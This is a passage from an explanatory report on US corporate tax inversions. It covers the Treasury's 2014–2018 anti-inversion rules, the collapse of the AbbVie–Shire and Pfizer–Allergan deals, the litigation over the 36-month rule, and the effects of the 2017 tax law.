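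Cooper was a real business, and Eaton expected to gain from combining with it. Marples and Gravelle report that tax benefits made up less than a third of the $535 million in savings that Eaton forecast for 2016. In a *Fact Sheet* (2016), the U.S. Treasury argued that companies typically made such deals mainly to reduce taxes rather than to grow their business. Eaton's forecast doesn't fit that description well, although a company seeking its shareholders' approval has some reason to emphasise the business gains.

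Other companies made similar deals. The drug maker Actavis merged with Warner Chilcott, an Irish company, in 2013, and Actavis shareholders received 77% of the combined company's stock. Perrigo, another drug company, also moved to Ireland, and the cable company Liberty Global moved to Britain. Pfizer tried to buy the British drug maker AstraZeneca in 2014 but failed. By 2012 Pfizer had $73 billion of foreign earnings that it had not brought home, and through an inversion, companies like it could use such money without paying the American tax.

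Three more deals followed in the summer of 2014. In June, the medical device maker Medtronic agreed to merge with Covidien, an Irish company in the same industry. In July, the Chicago-based drug maker AbbVie agreed to buy its competitor Shire for about $55 billion. The new parent would have its tax home in Britain, the Lincoln Daily News reported, but AbbVie planned to keep the operational headquarters in Chicago. The law review note *Notice 2014-52* (Flynt, 2014) cites a forecast that the deal would lower AbbVie's tax rate from 22% to 13% by 2016.

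Burger King announced in August that it would merge with Tim Hortons, the restaurant chain that had returned to Canada in 2009. The combined company would have its headquarters in Canada. The deal was much smaller than AbbVie's, but it drew a lot of attention because Burger King was a household name.

In July 2014, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew asked Congress to stop inversions with a retroactive law and called for "economic patriotism". Congress did not act. On September 22, the Treasury and the IRS published Notice 2014-52, *Rules Regarding Inversions and Related Transactions* (IRS 2014). The notice only announced planned regulations, but most of them would apply to any deal that closed from that day on. The law firm Davis Polk (2014) told its clients that the notice did not exempt companies that had already signed an agreement, so the new rules could apply to all three of the summer's deals.

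### Changing the size of the companies

Three of the rules in the notice dealt with ways of getting the ownership fraction below 80%.

A company could choose a foreign partner that held a lot of cash. Suppose Acme, the imaginary Ohio manufacturer, is worth 100 and merges with a foreign company worth 30, which consists of 20 in cash and a business worth 10. Acme's shareholders receive 100/130 of the new parent, or 77%. Under earlier regulations, the IRS ignored stock that a foreign parent issued for cash as part of the deal, but it counted stock backed by cash that the foreign company already held.

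Under the notice, the IRS looks at all the property in the new group that did not come from the American company. If more than half of it is passive, meaning mostly cash and securities, the IRS ignores the same proportion of the foreign shareholders' stock. Two-thirds of the foreign company's property in the example is cash, so the IRS ignores 20 of its shareholders' 30 shares. The ownership fraction becomes 100/110, or 91%, and the parent is American for tax purposes. If the foreign company instead had 15 in cash and a business worth 15, all 30 shares would count, because exactly half of its property would be passive. Banks and some other financial companies are exempt, since they hold such assets as part of their business.

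Acme could also make itself smaller. If it merges with a foreign company worth 20, its shareholders own 100/120 of the new parent, or 83%, which is too much. But suppose Acme, which normally pays no dividends, first pays out 30 to its shareholders. It is now worth 70, and they receive 70/90 of the new parent, or 78%. They lose nothing, since they also have the 30 in cash. The notice adds the 30 back, which restores the fraction to 83%.

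The rule on payouts covers the three years before the deal. It adds back only the part of a year's payouts that exceeds 110% of the yearly average over the three years before that year, so it doesn't affect ordinary dividends. If Acme had paid an average of $10 million a year and then paid $40 million, the IRS would add back $29 million. Share buybacks count as payouts, and so does cash that Acme provides to its own shareholders in the merger.

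The notice treats every unusually large payout by a company as part of a plan to avoid section 7874, so the IRS does not have to prove why the company made it. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it can also catch companies that had other reasons for paying. The IRS added an exception in 2015 because the rule could treat an ordinary cash takeover as an inversion. When a foreign buyer sets up a new company with cash and uses it to buy an American one, the buyer's stock in the new company doesn't count toward ownership. If the American company had made a large payout beforehand, its former shareholders could be treated as owning all of the new company even though they held no stock in it. The exception generally applies when they actually hold less than 5%.

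A company could also try to invert only one of its businesses. Suppose Acme puts its pump division under a new foreign company and then gives that company's shares to Acme's shareholders. The ownership calculation normally leaves out stock held within the same corporate group, so Acme might argue that the shares don't count because it briefly held them. The notice counts these shares, so the ownership fraction is 100% and the pump company is treated as American.

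### Reaching the untaxed foreign profit

The other main rules in the notice concerned what a group could do after inverting. They mattered most when the U.S. company's former shareholders owned between 60% and 80% of the new foreign parent.

In the earlier Irish example, the subsidiary had $87.50 left after Irish tax, and its American parent owed $22.50 in US tax if the subsidiary paid it the money as a dividend. Lending the money to the parent did not avoid the tax, because a 1962 law taxed such loans like dividends.

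After an inversion, though, the subsidiary could lend the $87.50 to the new foreign parent, which could use it to pay dividends to the group's shareholders. Tax lawyers called this a "hopscotch" loan because the money jumped over the American company. Under the notice, the IRS treats the loan as if the subsidiary had made it to the American company, so the $22.50 is due. This rule applies for ten years after the inversion.

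The tax on loans also depended on Americans owning more than half of the subsidiary. A foreign parent could therefore take the subsidiary out of American control by buying a majority of its stock. In one of the notice's examples, the parent pays the subsidiary for new stock that gives it a 60% stake. The IRS will treat this as if the parent had invested the money in the American company, which then passed it on to the subsidiary, so the subsidiary is still under American control for tax purposes.

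In a third method, the foreign parent sold some of its stock in the American company to that company's own foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary's cash went to the parent, and some groups argued that they owed no American tax on it. The notice blocked this argument for all foreign-owned groups, including those that had never inverted.

The notice did not change the two main tax savings from an inversion, which came from lower tax on future foreign profits and from earnings stripping. The IRS said it was considering rules on earnings stripping, and warned that any rule written only for inverted groups would cover those that had inverted since September 22, 2014. The National Law Review's *Inversion Transactions Addressed in Treasury Notice* (2014) concluded that in most cases the notice would reduce the tax benefits of an inversion without eliminating them.

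### AbbVie pays $1.6 billion to stop

A week after the notice, AbbVie's chief executive, Richard Gonzalez, told Shire's employees that he was "more energised than ever" about the merger, according to Chemistry World's *Treasury rule changes make inversion 'too uncertain' and remove financial benefits*. But in mid-October AbbVie's board withdrew its support, and the two companies ended the deal on October 20. AbbVie paid Shire a fee of about $1.64 billion and announced a $5 billion share buyback, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AbbVie and Shire agree to end $52-billion deal* (2014).

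AbbVie (2014) said that it still saw strategic reasons to combine the companies, but that changes in the tax rules meant the agreed price was no longer justified. According to a fuller explanation quoted in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *AbbVie's Board Withdraws Recommendation for $54.7 Billion Acquisition of Shire*, the most important benefit AbbVie had lost was the ability to use its "current and future global cash flows" tax-efficiently. The board also objected to the uncertainty the Treasury had created by using its powers so unexpectedly.

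AbbVie's explanation that the new rules ended the merger seems believable, since it had defended the deal until the rules changed. Any company that backs out of a merger has an obvious reason to blame the government, and one analyst told the Lincoln Daily News that AbbVie might be playing "hardball" to get a lower price, although he doubted that Shire would renegotiate. But AbbVie did not come back with a lower offer. It paid the $1.6 billion fee to get out, so its board must have expected to lose more than that by going ahead.

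Salix, an American drug company, had already dropped its $2.7 billion merger with the Italian company Cosmo in early October, which Flynt also attributes to the notice. The fruit company Chiquita canceled an inversion that autumn too, but the timing alone does not show that the notice was the reason.

### Why Burger King went ahead

Burger King completed its merger with Tim Hortons on December 12, 2014, and the new rules applied to it just as they would have applied to AbbVie. Medtronic also went ahead with its purchase of Covidien. It had planned to pay with earnings held abroad, but after the notice it decided to borrow instead, and it closed the deal in January 2015. Medtronic apparently still thought the merger was worth making without easy access to its foreign cash.

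The difference between the deals probably lies in how much each depended on that cash. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *First shoe drops for corporate inversions*, predicted that a merger with strong economic advantages apart from the trapped foreign profit would likely proceed. Suppose two companies each have to pay $12 billion more than the market price for a foreign partner, and each expects $15 billion of benefits in return:

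| Expected benefit | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the businesses | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Lower tax on future profits | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Using old foreign profits without American tax | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Total before the notice | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Total after the notice | $9 billion | $14 billion |

The notice removes the benefit in the third row. Company A should now cancel, because it would pay $12 billion for $9 billion of benefits, while Company B should still go ahead.

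By its own account, AbbVie resembled Company A. The evidence that Burger King resembled Company B is less direct. Tim Hortons had higher revenue than Burger King, and the Congressional Research Service (2016) cites one commentator who argued that it made sense to put the headquarters where the group did the most business. Another commentator granted that there might be business reasons for the merger but thought Congress should limit its tax benefits. The notice did not stop an American company from merging with a real, sufficiently large foreign business and basing the new parent in that business's country. The new parent could still benefit from lower tax on future profits.

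Companies kept announcing deals of this kind. In January 2016 Waste Connections, a rubbish collection company, agreed to merge with a Canadian competitor and move its headquarters to Canada. Its shareholders were to own 70% of the new company. Other companies arranged their mergers so that the American shareholders would own less than 60%, which also exempted them from the new rules on hopscotch loans and on taking subsidiaries out of American control.

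### The 2015 notice and parents in a third country

AbbVie's plan was unusual because it would have moved the company to a country that was home to neither AbbVie nor Shire. Shire was an Irish company for tax purposes, but the new parent was to be British. The Treasury and the IRS addressed such arrangements in November 2015 in Notice 2015-79, *Additional Rules Regarding Inversions and Related Transactions*.

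They argued that companies generally chose a third country for tax reasons. It might have a better tax treaty with the United States than the foreign partner's own country did, or weaker rules on profits that subsidiaries kept in tax havens. Under the 2015 notice, the IRS ignores the foreign shareholders' stock if a deal meets four conditions:

1. The new parent acquires substantially all of an existing foreign company, either directly or by buying its stock.
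2. That company supplies more than 60% of the group's property from outside the American company, not counting passive assets.
3. The new parent is resident for tax in a different country from the one where the foreign company was resident before the deal.
4. The ownership fraction would otherwise be at least 60% but less than 80%.

Suppose Acme's shareholders receive 65 shares in a new parent and the shareholders of a French company receive 35. If the parent is resident in France, the ownership fraction is 65% and the United States treats the parent as foreign. If the parent is resident in Ireland, the 35 French-held shares are excluded from the calculation. The fraction becomes 65/65, or 100%, and the United States treats the parent as American. The French company cannot avoid this by moving its own tax residence to Ireland as part of the same plan.

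The 2015 notice also closed a gap in the business activity test. Some countries determine a company's tax residence by where it is managed. A group with a quarter of its business in such a country could incorporate its new parent there but manage it from elsewhere, so that the parent was not a tax resident of that country. The IRS now requires the parent to be subject to tax there as a resident.

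The IRS also targeted foreign companies that acquired extra property to make themselves look larger. It clarified that it would ignore stock issued for any kind of property, including a working business, if avoiding section 7874 was a principal purpose of the acquisition. It also expanded the definition of inversion gain, which a company cannot offset with old losses, to include some gains from sales by the American company's foreign subsidiaries.

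Marples and Gravelle think the 2015 rules had less effect than the 2014 rules. The third-country rule would have been a serious problem for AbbVie if its shareholders had kept between 60% and 80% of the new company. But it applied only to deals that closed on or after November 19, 2015, more than a year after AbbVie had abandoned its deal.

### Whether the Treasury was rewriting the statute

Congress wrote the 80% threshold into section 7874, and several bills to lower it to 50% had failed to pass. Critics said the Treasury was now changing the law on its own. Lew's earlier statements supported their argument. He had said there were "limits to what we can do without legislative action", and that the Treasury would already be doing more if it had the authority to deal with inversions through its own rules. Gonzalez called the 2014 notice an "unprecedented unilateral action", as pharmaphorum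 reported in *AbbVie hits out at US Treasury as Shire bid dies*.

AbbVie also complained that the rules were selective. A group that had inverted in 2013 could still use hopscotch loans, while an otherwise identical group that inverted in late 2014 could not.

The Treasury based its reply on powers that Congress had given it. Section 7874 lets the Treasury "treat stock as not stock" and also calls for adjustments needed to prevent companies from avoiding the section's purposes. The rules on loans relied on a separate power to stop companies from avoiding the 1962 law "through reorganizations or otherwise". As for selectivity, a cutoff date spared companies that had completed their inversions under the old rules, and Congress had done much the same in 2004.

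This reply is convincing for the rules on cash and payouts. Section 7874 already excluded stock sold in a related public offering, and ignoring a foreign partner's large cash holdings or a special dividend modestly extends the same idea.

The third-country rule is harder to defend. The French shareholders in the example own 35% of the new parent because they contributed a real business, yet the IRS ignores their stock because of where the parent resides. The Treasury reasoned that Congress had set the threshold at 80% on the assumption that a merger with a sizeable foreign company probably had a purpose besides tax. It concluded that such a purpose was much less likely when the new parent was resident in a third country. That may be true, but section 7874 contains no such test, and the Treasury replaced Congress's general assumption with its own judgment about one type of deal.

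The Congressional Research Service found in September 2016 that no court had yet decided how far these powers reached. It suggested that the power to make "adjustments" might let the Treasury change the ownership thresholds in some circumstances. Business groups had sued a month earlier, but they were challenging a newer rule, from April 2016, on foreign companies that had grown by buying several American ones.

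## Pfizer, Allergan and the Treasury rules of 2016

### A merger worth $160 billion

The rule the business groups challenged had already stopped the largest inversion an American company ever planned. Pfizer, which had failed to buy AstraZeneca in 2014, announced in November 2015 that it would merge with Allergan, an Irish drug maker best known for Botox. Pfizer (2015) valued the deal at about $160 billion, including debt.

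Allergan was formally acquiring Pfizer. One of Allergan's subsidiaries would merge into Pfizer, and the Irish parent would then change its name to Pfizer plc. But Pfizer would be in charge. Its chief executive, Ian Read, would run the group from an operational headquarters in New York, and all 11 of its directors would sit on the 15-member board.

Pfizer expected the combined company to pay tax at 17% to 18%, compared with about 25% for Pfizer alone, according to Fortune (2015). That would save $70 million to $80 million on every $1 billion of profit. Pfizer also forecast more than $2 billion in operational savings over three years, but Fortune described the deal as "mostly, if not exclusively, about tax". Americans for Tax Fairness, which campaigned against the merger, estimated that Pfizer would avoid $35 billion in tax (The Christian Science Monitor, *Pfizer dodges $35 billion tax bill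 with overseas merger, report says*).

Pfizer's shareholders were to own about 56% of the new parent, and Allergan's 44%. Because 56% is below the 60% threshold, neither section 7874 nor the Treasury's 2014 and 2015 rules for inverted companies would have applied.

Pfizer kept its shareholders' stake in the merged company below 60% partly by offering over 30% more for Allergan than the two companies' earlier share prices implied. Without that premium, Allergan's shareholders would have received about 34 shares for every 56 that went to Pfizer's, and the ownership fraction would have been 56/90, or 62%. Fortune called the deal a "super inversion". Pfizer's American shareholders would still have owed capital gains tax on the share swap, since they would have held more than half of the new parent.

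### How Allergan had grown

Allergan was Irish because of an earlier inversion. According to Accounting Today's *Pfizer-Allergan Deal Faces Risk from U.S. Inversion Rules*, an American drug maker bought the Icelandic company Actavis in 2012 and took its name. In 2013 the company merged with Warner Chilcott and moved its tax address abroad, but kept its operating headquarters in the United States.

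The company then bought two much larger American businesses, Forest Laboratories for $25 billion and Allergan for $66 billion, and took Allergan's name in 2015. It paid for Allergan partly with its own stock. A foreign parent that issues stock to buy an American company becomes larger, so it can then merge with an even larger American company without the ownership fraction reaching 60%.

### Three years of American purchases

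On April 4, 2016, the Treasury and the IRS issued a rule against foreign companies growing through American acquisitions to prepare for another inversion. When the IRS calculates the ownership fraction, it now ignores stock that the foreign parent issued to buy American companies in the 36 months before it signed the new deal. Treasury Secretary Lew told reporters that day that "some companies are serial inverters", without naming any.

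Suppose a foreign parent is worth 100, of which 70 came from issuing stock to buy American companies in the past three years. It merges with an American company worth 120. Under the old calculation, the American company's shareholders own 55% of the combined company (120 of 220), and section 7874 does not apply. Under the new rule, the IRS ignores the 70, so their share is calculated as 80% (120 of 150) and the United States treats the parent as American. Before the rule, this parent could have merged with an American company worth almost 400 and still counted as foreign.

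IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2016) explains the concern that a foreign company could use each American purchase as a "platform" for a bigger one. Suppose a foreign company worth 30 makes three deals within three years, paying in stock each time:

| Foreign parent before the deal | American company | Ownership fraction before the rule | Ownership fraction under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
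| 30 | 43 | 59% | 59% |
| 73 | 105 | 59% | 78% |
| 178 | 256 | 59% | 90% |

Without the rule, a foreign business worth 30 becomes the parent of American businesses worth 404, and section 7874 never applies. If the same companies had all merged at once, the American shareholders would have owned 404 of the combined 434, or 93%.

An older regulation treated several purchases as one acquisition if they were part of a single plan. In the earlier example, it would have counted the 70 as American-owned stock, giving a fraction of 190/220, or 86%. But the IRS would have had to show that the foreign company was planning the last deal when it made the first. The 36-month rule applies with or without a plan.

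To work out how much stock to ignore, the IRS counts the shares the parent issued for the earlier American company, subtracts a proportional part of any shares the parent has since bought back, and multiplies the rest by the share price when the new deal closes. Suppose a parent with 40 million shares issued 10 million of them for an American company and later bought back 4 million. A quarter of the buyback, or 1 million shares, counts against the 10 million. At $50 a share, the IRS ignores 9 million shares worth $450 million.

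The rule exempts very small acquisitions. It also doesn't affect growth that the parent paid for entirely in cash, since the American company's owners received no stock. A company can wait until its earlier purchases are more than three years old. But when a company cancels a signed agreement and later signs a similar one, the IRS uses the first signing date if avoiding section 7874 was a principal purpose of the cancellation.

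Pfizer and Allergan signed their agreement in November 2015, so the 36 months covered Allergan's American deals from 2013 onwards. Wieczner (2016), in *Wall Street Is Betting the Pfizer-Allergan Deal Won’t Happen*, reports Credit Suisse's estimate that the rule would reduce the stake of Allergan's shareholders from 44% to 19%. Pfizer's shareholders would then have had 81%, just enough to make the new parent American. Marples and Gravelle cite an estimate from Americans for Tax Fairness that Pfizer's shareholders would have had roughly 70%, a stake that would have left the parent foreign but subject to restrictions.

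### Deals in several steps

Another April 2016 rule dealt with companies that moved abroad in stages. Suppose Acme has enough business in Britain to pass the 25% test and puts a British parent on top of the group. As part of the same plan, a new Irish company then acquires the British parent in exchange for its own stock. Under the earlier regulations, Acme could argue that the second step fell outside section 7874 because one foreign company was buying another.

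The new rule treats the Irish company as if it had also acquired Acme. Acme's original shareholders now own all of the Irish company, so the fraction is 100%. Because the group also has no substantial business in Ireland, the United States treats the Irish parent as American. The result is the same if the group adds a third or fourth foreign company. Marples and Gravelle point out that this rule has no three-year limit, but the steps must belong to one plan.

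The Treasury also put the rules from its 2014 and 2015 notices into formal regulations.

### Debt between related companies

On the same day, the Treasury proposed rules on earnings stripping, which it had not addressed in 2014. The rules applied to foreign-owned groups whether or not they had inverted, much as Olson had recommended in 2002.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Inversion Regulations and Proposed Earnings Stripping Regulations* (2016) explains that an American subsidiary could create debt without borrowing any money. For example, a subsidiary might give its foreign parent a $100 million IOU as a dividend and then pay the parent $5 million in interest each year. Deducting the interest would save the subsidiary $1.75 million a year at the 35% tax rate.

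Under the proposal, the IRS would treat the IOU as stock, so Acme could not deduct the payments. The same would apply if Acme borrowed cash from a related company and paid it out as a dividend. Acme could still deduct interest on a loan used to build a factory. The Treasury also wanted to make large groups document that their internal loans were real debts, and to let the IRS treat a loan as partly debt and partly stock.

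The Treasury later abandoned much of this. The final version of October 2016 dropped the power to split a loan and exempted short-term loans and debt issued by foreign companies, among other things. The Trump administration postponed and then revoked the documentation requirements, but it kept the core rule on debt that companies issue as dividends. According to International Tax Review's *Treasury and IRS revoke §385 Documentation Regulations and will revise Distribution Regulations*, the Treasury feared that removing this rule would again encourage companies to create interest deductions without making new investments. It promised to narrow the rule and issued final regulations in May 2020.

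### Pfizer withdraws

Investors reacted to the April 2016 rules before the companies did. On April 5, Allergan's shares fell by more than 16%, to as low as $230. Pfizer's offer was worth $356 a share that day, so investors clearly doubted the merger would happen. One analyst told Wieczner that the price implied the deal was "95% dead".

A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Pfizer's lawyers had suggested ways to rescue the inversion, but that Pfizer expected the Treasury to block those too. The source said that Ian Read, Pfizer's chief executive, still believed in the business case for the merger but was unwilling to fight the government in court. Fortune's *Pfizer Could Be Abandoning Its Deal With Allergan* (2016), which included these comments, also reported that either company could leave the deal if a change in American law would cause the combined company to count as American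 for tax. The company that left would owe the other up to $400 million for its expenses.

The companies ended the deal on April 6, two days after the Treasury's announcement. Pfizer (2016) said they had concluded that the new rules were an "Adverse Tax Law Change" under their agreement. Their conclusion supports the 81% estimate over the 70% one, because the exit clause required a change that would make the parent American.

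Pfizer paid $150 million for Allergan's expenses, about 0.1% of the value of the deal. AbbVie had paid about 3% to get out of its merger with Shire. Pfizer signed its agreement a year after AbbVie's deal collapsed, so its lawyers had good reason to prepare for a change in the rules.

Allergan's chief executive, Brent Saunders, complained that the Treasury had done "a very fine job of constructing a rule here" to stop the merger, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *New tax-inversion rules kill proposed Allergan-Pfizer merger* (2016). The Treasury later denied that it had targeted any one transaction. The rule is worded generally, and section 7874 did have a real weakness in allowing a chain of ever larger purchases. But the Treasury acted while the Pfizer merger, the largest example, was pending, and it applied the rule to deals that companies had signed but not completed, so officials very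 likely had Pfizer in mind.

The rule did not stop every merger with a company that had once inverted. Johnson Controls, an American manufacturer, still merged with Tyco that year. Tyco had left the United States in 1997, far too long ago for its inversion to count.

### Chamber of Commerce v. IRS

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Texas Association of Business sued in federal court in Texas in August 2016. In a filing published by Tax Notes, they argued that the Treasury had no power to make the 36-month rule, had changed its policy arbitrarily, and had not given the public a chance to comment first. The Chamber pointed out that Congress had written a specific number into section 7874, which does not apply if the foreign company's shareholders own more than 40% of the merged company. Allergan's shareholders would have owned 44%.

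The court first had to decide whether it could hear the case, because the Anti-Injunction Act bars most lawsuits that try to stop the government from collecting a tax. It held that the Act did not bar this one. If it had ruled the other way, a company might have had to complete its merger, pay the tax and then sue for a refund, and few boards would take that risk with a $160 billion deal.

In September 2017 the court ruled that the Treasury had the power to make the rule. According to the IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018), the judge relied on the broad authority Congress had given the Treasury to "treat stock as not stock" and to prevent companies from avoiding section 7874. Using that authority could "substantially alter a calculation under the statute" in some cases. The judge also found that the Treasury had explained its reasons well enough.

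The court struck the rule down anyway because of how the Treasury had issued it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before the rule takes effect. According to the court's opinion, in Tax Notes' *Court Issues Amended Opinion Invalidating Anti-Inversion Rule*, the Treasury issued the 36-month rule as a temporary regulation with immediate effect and published the same text as a proposal for comment. The public could therefore comment only after the rule was in force.

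The decision came almost 18 months after Pfizer had abandoned its merger, too late to revive it. The Treasury had already got the result it wanted with a rule it had issued unlawfully.

If an agency takes comments before issuing a rule, though, companies can rush to finish their deals while it reads the comments. Congress had dealt with this in 2004 by making section 7874 retroactive. The Treasury might have managed something similar by announcing the 36-month rule as a plan, taking comments, and then applying the final version from the date of the announcement. It had already applied the rules in its 2014 and 2015 notices from the dates it announced them.

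### The final rules of 2018

The government appealed, but it also fixed the procedural mistake. In July 2018 the Treasury and the IRS reissued the 36-month rule as a final regulation, this time after considering public comments. Two weeks later the appeals court let the government drop its appeal. The Trump administration thus kept a rule that the Obama administration had written.

Most comments on the 2016 regulations were about this rule, and nearly all of those supported it. One commenter said the rule exceeded the Treasury's authority. The Treasury replied by citing the Texas court, which had just rejected the same argument.

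The final rule kept the 36-month period. The IRS said that without a time limit it could be difficult to identify all of a company's older American purchases, and that later spin-offs and acquisitions could make it harder to tell which stock came from which purchase. The rule made only small changes, such as no longer counting an earlier acquisition that only moved an American company within the same foreign-owned group. Latham & Watkins (2018) told clients that a foreign company that issues stock for an American business must now track that stock for 36 months.

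Deals completed before July 12, 2018, generally remained subject to the 2016 version of the rules, according to BDO's *Treasury and IRS Issue Final Anti-Inversion Regulations*. It is unclear how much effect this had for the 36-month rule, since the court had invalidated its 2016 version.

### Agency power after 2024

In June 2024 the Supreme Court made agency rules easier to challenge. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. But it also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion over a question, in which case judges must respect that discretion and make sure the agency stays within the limits Congress set.

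The 36-month rule seems fairly safe under this approach. Congress explicitly gave the Treasury the power to disregard stock, and the Texas court based its decision on that power. Another court could still disagree, since a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

The Treasury's 25% test of business activity may be easier to challenge, because Congress wrote only that the activities must be "substantial". The Treasury can point to its general power to write regulations that carry out section 7874. But a company like Acme in the earlier example, which failed the test only because most of its customers were outside Britain, could argue that its British business is substantial in the ordinary sense. Before 2024, a judge might have deferred to the Treasury's definition, but would now have to decide whether Congress had left the definition to the Treasury and, if it had not, what "substantial"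 means.

The Treasury has recently become more cautious about rules of this kind. In 2025 it announced plans to withdraw a rule on certain payments within multinational companies after critics questioned its legal authority, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Aims to Withdraw Disregarded Payment Loss Rules*. That November it dropped part of a proposal on the 1% tax on share buybacks, as Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Scraps ‘Funding Rule’ in Stock-Buyback Tax Regulations* (2025) reported. That part would have taxed a foreign company's buybacks if its American subsidiaries had indirectly funded them to avoid the tax.

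Hogan Lovells' *Treasury Course Corrects, Pulling Two Heavily Criticized Reg Packages* links this caution to two executive orders that directed agencies to repeal costly regulations and to withdraw ten old ones for each new one. The Supreme Court's decision may also have contributed.

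## The 2017 tax law and the evidence on what stopped inversions

### A smaller reward for leaving

While the Treasury was defending its rules in court, Congress changed the tax system that companies had inverted to escape. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, enacted on December 22, 2017, cut the federal corporate rate from 35% to 21%. It also let American companies bring home dividends from their foreign subsidiaries without paying further American tax on them.

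To keep companies from shifting all their profits abroad, Congress added a minimum tax on foreign profits. It applied to what an American company's foreign subsidiaries earned each year beyond a 10% return on their buildings and equipment. The company deducted half of that amount and owed 21% on the rest, which made the rate 10.5%. It could then subtract 80% of the foreign tax already paid. In the earlier Irish example, a subsidiary earned $100 and paid $12.50 in Irish tax. If it owned little equipment, its American parent now owed 50 cents ($10.50 less $10) instead of $22.50.

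Earnings stripping also became less profitable, because each dollar of deducted interest saved 21 cents instead of 35. As Marples and Gravelle explain, the law also limited interest deductions to 30% of a company's adjusted profit. The old limit was 50% and applied only to companies with heavy debts. Acme, which earned $100 in the United States and paid its Bermuda parent $40 in interest, could now deduct only $30 of it that year. Another new minimum tax, for large companies, added back some of their deductible payments to related companies abroad.

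| | Before 2018 | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| American tax on $100 of profit taxed at 12.5% in Ireland | $22.50, when brought home | $0.50, at once |
| American tax on $100 of profit in a country with no corporate tax | $35, when brought home | $10.50, at once |
| Tax saved in a year by paying a foreign parent $40 in interest | $14 | $6.30 |

The middle row makes the new law look more generous than it was, because companies had often put off paying the $35 indefinitely. *Startup Ltd* (Morse 2013), an article on where new companies incorporate, cites estimates that American tax took only about 3% to 6% of multinationals' foreign business profits. A company with most of its foreign profit in tax havens might therefore owe more under the minimum tax than it had been paying, and a foreign parent could still help it avoid that tax. Many inverting companies earned their profits from patents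 and other intangible assets, and Marples and Gravelle think it unclear whether the new system treated such companies better or worse than the old one.

The law also taxed the profits that companies had already built up abroad, at 15.5% if they held them in cash and 8% otherwise, whether or not they brought the money home. The tax removed the benefit that had mattered so much to AbbVie, since companies no longer had untaxed foreign profits for an inversion to free up.

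### Penalties for companies that still inverted

Congress also added penalties for companies that inverted with an ownership fraction from 60% up to 80%. Lyon (2020), in *Insights on Trends in U.S. Cross-Border M&A Transactions*, lists four:

- A company that inverts within ten years of the law owes 35% on its old foreign profits instead of 15.5% or 8%. If Acme has already paid $15.5 million on $100 million of foreign cash, inverting costs it another $19.5 million.
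- Shareholders pay ordinary income tax rates on the new parent's dividends, which are higher than the rates on most dividends.
- The minimum tax on payments to related foreign companies also counts what the company pays them for goods.
- The excise tax on insiders' stock-based pay is 20% instead of 15%, so an executive with $20 million of such pay owes $4 million instead of $3 million.

The 35% penalty lapses in December 2027. Marples and Gravelle suggest that Congress could extend it or make it permanent.

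None of the four applies to a merger with an ownership fraction of 59%. In March 2018, less than three months after the law passed, the Ohio car-parts maker Dana announced a merger with a British business that would have moved its headquarters to Britain. Dana's shareholders would have owned less than 60% of the combined company. The deal failed only because the shareholders of GKN, which owned the British business, accepted a rival offer. By contrast, the insurer Assurant had restructured a planned merger in January 2018 so that it would stay American.

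### Inversions had already slowed

Foreign takeovers of American companies fell sharply before the 2017 law took effect. Marples and Gravelle cite figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, showing that acquisitions from Ireland fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. Acquisitions from all countries fell 15% in 2016 and 32% in 2017. The American corporate tax rate was 35% throughout, so a lower rate cannot explain the decline. Marples and Gravelle consider the Treasury's rules an important factor in the decline of inversions by merger.

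The Irish figures are a rough measure of inversions, though, because they include ordinary takeovers and a few huge deals can dominate a year. The $66 billion purchase of Allergan by its Irish-based rival, which was not an inversion, would account for more than a third of the 2015 total. Companies may also have been waiting in 2017 for Congress to act on tax reform. Pfizer's chief executive said that summer that big deals were generally on hold for that reason. The drop in 2016 is therefore better evidence that the Treasury's rules had an effect than the one in 2017.

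The Congressional Budget Office, however, counted seven completed inversions in 2015, as many as in the previous record year, 2012. Companies completed at least six more in 2016. That year Cardtronics, which operates cash machines, even announced that it would use the 25% business activity test to move to Britain.

The companies proposing inversions became larger. The ten that proposed them in the first nine months of 2014 had more assets than all 48 that had inverted over the previous two decades. Only four of the ten completed the move. In the drug industry, the nine companies that inverted by the end of 2015 held about 3% of the industry's assets, while the four that canceled in 2014 held 20%.

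The Treasury did not cause all of those cancellations. Pfizer alone held 18% of the industry's assets, and its bid for AstraZeneca failed because the two companies could not agree. The pharmacy chain Walgreens decided to keep its tax home in the United States in August 2014, a month before the Treasury's notice, and its chief executive mentioned public and political pressure. Companies may also have been running out of suitable foreign partners, since a merger needs to make some business sense and requires a partner of the right size.

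AbbVie and Pfizer are more convincing cases. Each gave up a signed agreement within weeks or days of a new rule, when the tax rate had not changed. These cases and the drop in inversions in 2016 suggest that the look-through rules stopped the largest inversions, while smaller companies kept finding ways to leave.

The Congressional Budget Office's study also suggests that section 7874 made inversions less valuable for the companies that still inverted. Worldwide taxes as a share of earnings fell by an average of 15 percentage points for companies that inverted before the 2004 law, but by only 6 points for those that inverted after it. The office attributes the difference to how easily the earlier companies could move to a country with no corporate tax. But it could use only 26 of the 52 inversions it examined, mostly because the other companies had losses, and averages from so few companies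 can be misleading. Tax rates were also falling for companies that did not invert. Seida and Wempe found a drop about a third as large among those in their sample.

In the same study, the office projected that new inversions and other profit shifting would cost the government about $12 billion in 2027, or 2.5% of corporate tax revenue. It published that figure three months before Congress cut the corporate tax rate, so the figure is of little use for estimating what inversions cost today.

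### What the lower rate may have changed

Lyon, who works for the accounting firm PwC, compared mergers in the two years before the 2017 law with those in the two years after. American companies' average spending on foreign businesses rose 50%, from $227 billion a year in 2016 and 2017 to $339 billion a year in 2018 and 2019. Foreign companies' average spending on American businesses fell 25%, from $415 billion a year to $309 billion.

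Lyon argues that the rules against inversions cannot explain this change. Inversions made up less than 3% of foreign acquisitions by value in 2016 and 2017, so stopping all of them would have reduced the total only slightly. He concludes that the figures are consistent with the 2017 tax law having made the United States a more attractive home for multinationals.

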